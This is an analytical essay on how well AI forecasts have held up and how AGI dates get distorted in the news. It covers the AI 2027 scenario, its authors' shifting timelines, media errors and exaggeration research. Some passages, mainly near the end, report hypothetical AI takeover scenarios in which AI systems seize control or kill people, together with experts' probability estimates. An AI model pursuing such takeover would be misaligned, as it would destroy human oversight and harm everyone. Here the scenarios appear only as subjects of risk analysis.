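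Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It listed the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion a year, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion. Their main error was failing to foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold.

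### What company leaders said

Todd concludes that company leaders were the only group that was usually too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The results are much worse on AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had marked one of five settled forecasts as a hit and four as misses, and three of the misses were by company leaders. A site that collects the boldest claims will find more misses than one that collects all claims. The Ledger also doesn't separate forecasts that came true late from those that never did, which matters when judging the three leaders.

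In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought AI might be writing "essentially all" code within a year. Six months later AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. Amodei then said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but when the head of another software company pressed him, he conceded that this was not true of all of Anthropic. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast came true late for them. But his original forecast was about code in general, and there it remains a miss, or at least unproven, since nobody counts all the code in the world.

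Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes a softer prediction by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, that within a year AI would do "probably … maybe half the development" on one project. Only someone inside Meta could check that, and he hedged it twice, so almost any result would be consistent with it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted at the start of 2025 that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, might join the workforce that year. In programming they largely did. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for other tasks, such as booking travel, attracted few users in 2025, so the prediction was too early for most other office work.

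Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed more clearly. At the end of 2026, AI can prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, so the claim has come true in mathematics about a year late, but in some other fields it still hasn't. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews evidence that AI still struggles to run a business, which many people of ordinary intelligence can do. Musk did not define "smarter", which makes his claim as hard to settle as "AGI 2027".

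| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened by then | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Perhaps true in parts of Anthropic | Late for AI companies, not shown for all code |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | True in programming | Late for most other work |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | False | True in mathematics, false overall |

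These errors are smaller than those in the promises about driverless cars, where Ford and Tesla were off by at least five years. The comparison favors the AI leaders, though, because they were forecasting only months ahead and have had less time to be wrong. Todd's rule also covers just 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it gives little reason to multiply their forecasts of AGI by the same factor.

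The ledger's only hit is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did. He could have made it while expecting to lose, so it is weaker evidence of his foresight than the word "hit" suggests.

### How fast has reality followed AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* contains dozens of dated details. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each of their scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that the real world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. It actually reached that value in October, six months after publication,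 so on that measure alone the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

They then averaged the multipliers by category (compute, revenue, test scores and so on), which gave 58–66% of the scenario's pace, and summarised this as roughly 65%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the category figure the better guide. Averaging by category at least prevents a subject with many predictions from dominating the result, but the choice of method changes the result by up to about 25 percentage points. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

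The details differ a great deal:

- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.
- Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was behind too, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

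METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. The lower one is the fairer grade for readers, since the published curve was the forecast they saw.

The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so it preferred a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

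As more data arrived during 2026, the authors raised the multiplier to about 75% in July. By the same arithmetic, the events would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Todd regards the scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made. He points out that it followed its authors' modal forecast, which was earlier than their median, so the fact that events have run somewhat behind it does not discredit it. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet so that others could check them.

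In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the scenario is much further from reality than this. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of the tasks that AI handles there at 80% success. He calculates that time horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as either. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies.

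Both gradings can be correct, because they measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with a way of checking the answer, while real research is untidy and depends on what colleagues are doing. Naam's comparison is closer to the scenario's central question of whether AI can take over AI research. But revenue, another practical measure, is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

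### Test scores, AGI and the economy

People who forecast test scores well are not necessarily good at forecasting AGI. Among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to how large they thought the risks to humanity were by 2100.

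Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. Erdil's reason may be that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work hard. If that is right, even a score of 100% on every test in the tables above might not settle their disagreement.

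Another of the tournament's forecasts can be tested directly in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been most accurate where they predicted little change. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters also expected AI to have had no large effects on total output or employment by now, and it has had none. But the use of AI at work grew faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

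These results are compatible with the surprises about revenue. A combined $100 billion a year is a very large sum for two young companies but only about 0.3% of the American economy, so their sales can double again without much effect on national statistics. A prediction of no large effect on total employment would have been right in every year since AI research began, so its success is little help in predicting when such an effect will come.

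## How did "2027" travel from a forecast to the headlines?

Events have moved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* projected, according to its authors' own grading, but much of the public attention went to the year in its title rather than the details they graded. That year came from the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. He had changed his forecast many times before publishing it and has changed it several times since.

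### Kokotajlo's forecast before the scenario

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project collected past statements by him and his co-author Eli Lifland. The table shows each man's median year for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
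| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (scenario published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two earliest figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match people by 2040, and the group later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come earlier or later than AGI, so part of the 20-year drop during 2020 may be due to the change in what was being forecast.

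His median reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for two years. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly, he said, because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about how much AI would still lack after mastering the standard tests. The scenario came out two months later.

### Why the title kept 2027

The authors began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. By publication his median was no longer 2027, and they said so. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, announced *AI 2027* on his site under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In Alexander (2025), *Introducing AI 2027*, he asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He said they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because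 it would be annoying to change".

Lifland later gave the same practical reason at more length in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the research podcast AXRP. He said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. A scenario's events depend on one another, so changing the date of one means rewriting the rest.

Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The other team members' median forecasts were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

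The group explained soon afterwards why its most likely year came before its median. A stock market crash, a war over Taiwan or widespread public unrest could each delay AI. If each has a 30% chance of happening, a story that follows the most likely course leaves out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story without delays can therefore be the most likely single story even though at least one delay is more likely than none.

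The scenario's website was less clear than Alexander's post. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI. In a box about uncertainty, the AI Futures Project wrote that over the course of 2027 AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, and that this was "roughly our median guess". The guess seems to be about how long that change would take, because the next words allow for it to happen up to five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily have thought it also covered the year it would happen.

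On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note near the top of the page. They wrote that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 had been the modal (most likely) year, and that the medians had been "somewhat longer".

### The first months

The scenario spread much faster than its authors expected. A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that the website had received almost a million visitors and that 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo had also appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova discussed the scenario on their own podcast.

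Video adaptations of the scenario later reached more people than the website had in those first weeks. 80,000 Hours, which made one of them, reports that the videos had millions of views. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario.

Some early coverage included a condition but left out the probabilities. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* met Kokotajlo and Lifland for a column that appeared as the scenario came out, and the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* reprinted it as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Roose described Kokotajlo writing four milestones on a whiteboard. AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold", a superhuman researcher by the middle of that year, and a superintelligent researcher in late 2027 or early 2028. Full superintelligence would follow soon after. The passage gives the order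 and dates accurately but omits that Kokotajlo thought this sequence would probably take longer.

By July 2025 a sympathetic podcast was presenting the scenario as a plain prediction. Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance* (2025) told listeners that *AI 2027* "predicts a world where humans lose control over our destiny" within a few years. But people keep control in one of the scenario's two endings. The podcast's introduction did add that people don't have to accept the specific forecast to worry about where AI companies are heading.

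The authors' bets are a better guide to what they believed. Soon after the launch, they bet a sceptic, Diego Basch, $100 at even odds that AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Even odds suit someone who thinks the chance is about 50%. Someone confident of 2027 could have offered him much better odds and still expected to win.

Lifland told AXRP that he had seen only about a one-in-ten chance of AI 2027 getting more attention than it did. He thought the name was one reason so many people focused on the timing, and some of them were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon.

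### The stories of January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecast moved later mainly because of better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The group said these corrections had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

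Within days, newspapers and technology sites were reporting a postponed apocalypse:

- *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".
- The *Daily Mirror*'s was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".
- The business magazine *Inc* ran *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026).
- eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subheading "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End".

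The new model predicts when AI will reach certain abilities. It has no date for human extinction, so there was none to delay. The older scenario gave one only in its darker ending, where AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

In its January correction, the AI Futures Project listed three other errors and named the outlets that it thought had made them.

| Outlet | Treated 2027 as a confident forecast | Compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure | Gave Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
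|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Independent* | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| *The Washington Post* | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| *Inc* | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The clearest case of false confidence is an article in *Inc*. According to a blog that reposted it, the article opened with "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." In the scenario, AI comes close to automating coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent around December, but nothing like the end of the world happens in April. The mistake may have arisen because the scenario was published in April 2025.

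The sentence also presents a possibility as a certainty. According to Lifland, many of the authors thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI hostile to human goals would kill everyone if it took over. His own estimate is now below 50%.

The outlets were wrong to compare the old forecast's most likely year with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median, which was 2032 for full automation of coding. The group's own pages also gave two other dates for the same milestone. The median of many runs with Lifland's settings was late 2030, and he settled on mid-2032 after allowing for the model's possible mistakes.

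The third error gave the stories their most repeated date, 2034. The model's website lets visitors enter their own assumptions, and it opened with Lifland's because he was the first author. The graphs were labeled as his, but journalists attributed the result to Kokotajlo, who was better known and whose own median for AGI was December 2030. *Inc* made the same mistake, although the group didn't list it. The reposted article says that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2034.

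*The Independent* did better than the table suggests. Its article *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly reported that 2027 had been the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It also quoted Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030" and credited 2034 to the group's new modelling, not to him. But it didn't explain why the two dates differed, and it described "about a three-year delay", which doesn't fit a move from late 2027 to 2034. It also used a post by Kokotajlo on X to explain the December model, though the group dates that post to November, before the model came out.

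Shorter versions of the story also contained errors. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, repeated the move to 2034 and put the scenario's possible human extinction in the mid-2030s instead of 2030.

After the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland's median moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. The headlines implied a delay of about seven years. Roughly one of those years came from starting at the mode instead of the median, and two and a half came from a real change in Kokotajlo's view. The other three and a half came from replacing Kokotajlo's settings with Lifland's and from giving a date for superintelligence, which is a later milestone than AGI.

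The authors are partly to blame. They admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modal year very prominently, and they changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. His November post had also said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, so reporters had some reason to present the revision as news about AI. But readers who concluded that AI had slowed down were mostly wrong, because most of the revision corrected the old model.

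### Earlier again

The forecasts began to move earlier almost at once. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2 April 2026) brought forward the dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. That reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast that the January stories had exaggerated.

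They had changed their minds for several reasons. New AI models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon doubled every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had estimated earlier. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.

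In July the group published *AI 2040*, a proposal for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. That year is a goal, not a forecast. Someone who had seen only the dates 2027, 2034 and then 2040 might think the group kept postponing its prediction, but its forecasts had been getting earlier since the spring.

The August update again moved the dates slightly earlier and also changed the method. Lifland and colleagues had become unhappy with relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any length does. They preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies and extend that trend. After this update, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI able to replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029.

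### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimated that the company was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that historical rate. It also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (apparently 2 to the power of 0.8). Their August forecasts had become badly out of date in less than three months. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

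Five days after METR's assessment came out, the group published its forecast that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, with a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The forecasters had tried several ways of estimating when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
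| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The results are close together, but they aren't independent, because most rest on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it, which the forecasters named as the biggest single influence on their views. METR's range is also wide. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, the same calculation gives an effect of 1.2 to 2.4. An effect at the low end would have been much less surprising and would give a later date under the last method in the table. The forecasters acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

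### The replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not quite with its size. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility. He also thought many were reacting to the wrong event, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was moving, and people who took those statements seriously should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

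He and the AI Futures Project may disagree by only 10 or 20 percentage points, but their forecasts would seem to contradict each other in a report that gave only the year.

Karthik Tadepalli disagreed more deeply. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he soon became less comfortable with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, begins by noting that METR assessed how AI speeds up AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think this next step will be slow, because AI will need hard-to-collect data from other kinds of work. METR's figures give them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a SAR.

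His other arguments do concern the SAR. One is that Anthropic may have sped up partly by using more computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, letting that computing power grow at twice its usual rate makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. That explains a modest part of a doubling and leaves a factor of about 1.6 (2 divided by 1.24) for AI and everything else, which is close to the group's figure of 1.7.

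Tadepalli's stronger argument is that AI doesn't help researchers as much as they think. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. His explainer had used a more cautious figure of seven. He calculated that if even seven were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI. He calculates from this that AI makes their work only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.10–1.12 times as fast.

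The comparison understates AI's help, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. They would presumably give up more to avoid having no AI at all. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher than his figure. But multiplying his figure for AI's effect by the 1.24 for computing power gives about 1.4, far short of the doubling that METR estimated. If he is right about both, either Anthropic's progress has accelerated much less than METR's central estimate, though still within its range, or something else has contributed a good deal.

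He also points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had stopped counting among the leaders. If the best private AI models were now decisive for research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Instead, DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely caught up with its rivals' public models. This suggests that private models aren't yet decisive, but DeepMind could have caught up for other reasons, such as Google's large supply of computers. He also accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

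### The old date and the new one

The January story was still circulating in the autumn. On 12 October 2026 the website Auton AI News published Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, which reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year had been his median that January, and he had since brought his forecast forward twice. The article presented a date the group had corrected nine months earlier as news, but one article on a small site can't show how many people still believed the old story.

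The press also covered the return to 2027. On 19 November the government technology site Nextgov published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The rest of its headline was about experts who think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Nextgov's sister site, Defense One, also ran the article. Both sites are aimed mainly at officials and contractors, while January's delay had appeared in national newspapers in Britain and the United States. Those newspapers may have covered the November forecast too, and a proper comparison would require counting articles from both months.

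Croxton's headline was more cautious than the forecasters' own. The full title of their November post includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The probabilities, and the condition that nobody slows development down, appear only in the body of the post.

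## Why do single years spread while their caveats get lost?

People learned of the errors in the January 2026 stories about *AI 2027* because the forecasters had kept a record of their old dates and published corrections. Few forecasts are checked this way, but most reach the public by a similar route. A forecaster writes a paper or gives a talk, and somebody condenses it into an abstract, a press release or a post. A reporter turns that into a news story, and an editor may write the headline. Other sites rewrite the story without reading the source, and people share the headline on social media. Each writer usually has less space than the last and knows less about how the forecaster chose the date.

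This shortening is more likely to remove a forecast's probability than its year. "AI could outdo people at everything by 2047" still makes sense without the original 50% probability, and readers can't tell from the sentence that a number is missing. If the year were missing instead, they would ask "by when?" Conditions are even easier to lose, because they often come in a separate sentence or, in a talk, some minutes later.

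### Exaggeration in health news

The best measurements of how claims change between a paper and the news come from medicine. Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues published *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* in 2014. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories on the same research. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

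| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but their stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the university's press release already had. Part of this link may exist because everyone who writes about certain findings is tempted to exaggerate them. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little from them.

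The comparison with AI dates is limited because the graders could check every health story against a paper, whereas many AI dates begin in a podcast or a blog post, with no paper or press office. Losing a probability is also a different fault from the three in the table. But the finding suggests looking for the error close to the source first. *AI 2027* has a year in its title that was earlier than its authors' medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute's heading left out the condition on its experts' date of 2050. A reporter who repeated either would have been copying the forecasters' mistake.

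Retelling can also distort a message. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had people pass information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate. Impressions of how dangerous the chemical was were passed on more reliably than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already believed. If AI forecasts spread in the same way, someone at the end of the chain may learn that an expert is alarmed without learning what the expert estimated. Unlike the people in the experiment, though, readers on social media can often click through to the original.

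### Who speaks about AI in the news

In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) analysed 3,560 articles that 13 popular outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. About 44% were about the economy, mostly AI at work, and 23% were about products. Another 26% dealt with AI's effects on society, prominently deepfakes and elections. Companies and their leaders appeared often, which Hernandes and Corsi take as a sign of strong corporate influence. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since a reporter can name a company without quoting it or accepting its view.

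Research on other countries has found similar patterns. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that industry led the discussion of AI in six mainstream British outlets, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. Journalists often presented AI as a solution to problems such as cancer and rarely questioned that claim. The three later argued that British news encourages people to expect "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", an impression of general ability that comes from overstating what AI can do and neglecting its drawbacks and risks. Such coverage can make AGI seem close without giving a date. Hernandes and Corsi summarise research on Canada which found that reporters often quoted experts who supported AI, and that these experts tended to present disputed questions in ways that suited their own institutions.

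Journalists' working conditions help explain this. Specialist science reporters are expensive, so most newsrooms have few of them, and generalists under pressure to write more have little time to question technical claims. Rewriting other outlets' stories is quicker. The most common four-word phrase in the Brazilian articles was "The New York Times", which appeared 119 times. Some of those mentions were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but in others the newspaper was the source of the story.

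None of these studies counted how often reporters keep the probability, definition or condition that came with an AGI date, and apparently no one else has either. The studies suggest that the public hears dates from companies more often than dates from academics. But they mostly cover the years before 2025, and several of the best-known dates since then came from people who want AI development to slow down.

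Reporters, too, can find such people hard to assess. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that Coxon could report what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. He complained that the media too rarely make this distinction. The complaint is fair, because an insider's job lends authority to a date that it may not have helped him estimate. But Marcus's own headline ended "by 2030", although Coxon's five years would run to September 2031.

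### Choosing a number from a survey

A survey gives reporters several dates to choose from. In the abstract of their 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues reported that AI researchers saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance of it automating all human jobs within 120 years. *New Scientist*'s headline, "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts", used the earlier date and turned even odds into a plain prediction. The jobs question would have given a date of about 2136.

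The 2023 survey also gave headline writers a choice of two dates, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. VentureBeat's headline also used the date for tasks, but it kept the 50% probability. AI Impacts had made that date the easier choice by giving it first in its abstract and introducing the date for occupations with "However". An early date is also bigger news than a late one, and "beats humans at all tasks" sounds as though it covers every job. Two headlines aren't enough to show which of these reasons matters most.

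The choice of date affected what readers learned more than the missing probability did. Someone who saw only 2047 could work out that experts were unsure of the year, but would have no reason to suspect that the same experts, asked a very similar question, had given a date 69 years later.

### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first lecture at length. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

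He explained that he meant AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with nobody, including the American president, able to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but if companies built AI as fast as possible, he thought a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped that governments would slow development and reduce the risk, though it would still be "exceptionally high". He saw a meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, but placed much of the risk later.

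Two months earlier, in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had already put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not precise or stable estimates. A week after the lectures began, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Christiano gave more figures.

| Where | Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
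|---|---|---|---|---|
| September post | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September post | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | None | "High risk" |
| Lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | About even |
| Podcast | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |

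These answers are compatible because they concern different events, periods and conditions. A reporter can support almost any level of alarm by choosing which row to quote. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by an AI timeline, including the arrival of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover and everyone's death. Christiano had distinguished several of these, but a headline has room for only one.

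Many outlets chose a different sentence from the lecture. Christiano had said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The *Newsweek* headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, applied this to every reader, including those more likely to die of something else, such as an 85-year-old with heart disease. The article quoted his original words and mentioned three years, but gave no probability or condition. Wells gave a careful account of the lecture but ran it under the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us".

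That subheading repeats the confusion about modal years, but with causes of death. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident, 18% of dying of heart disease, 17% of dying of cancer, and 45% of dying of one of many rarer causes. AI is then the most likely single cause of her death, but there is an 80% chance that something else kills her. Christiano was talking about the most likely cause, and he did not say that AI would probably kill most people.

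In her Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) kept the three-year figure, calling it a "three-year alarm bell". She quoted the opening sentence and the warning about the next six to 12 months but left out the coin flip, its condition and the statement that much of the risk lies further out.

*Gizmodo*'s headline was as alarming as *Newsweek*'s, but its story was much fuller. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) included the coin flip with its condition, and the 4% and 15% figures from September. Dellinger also quoted Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

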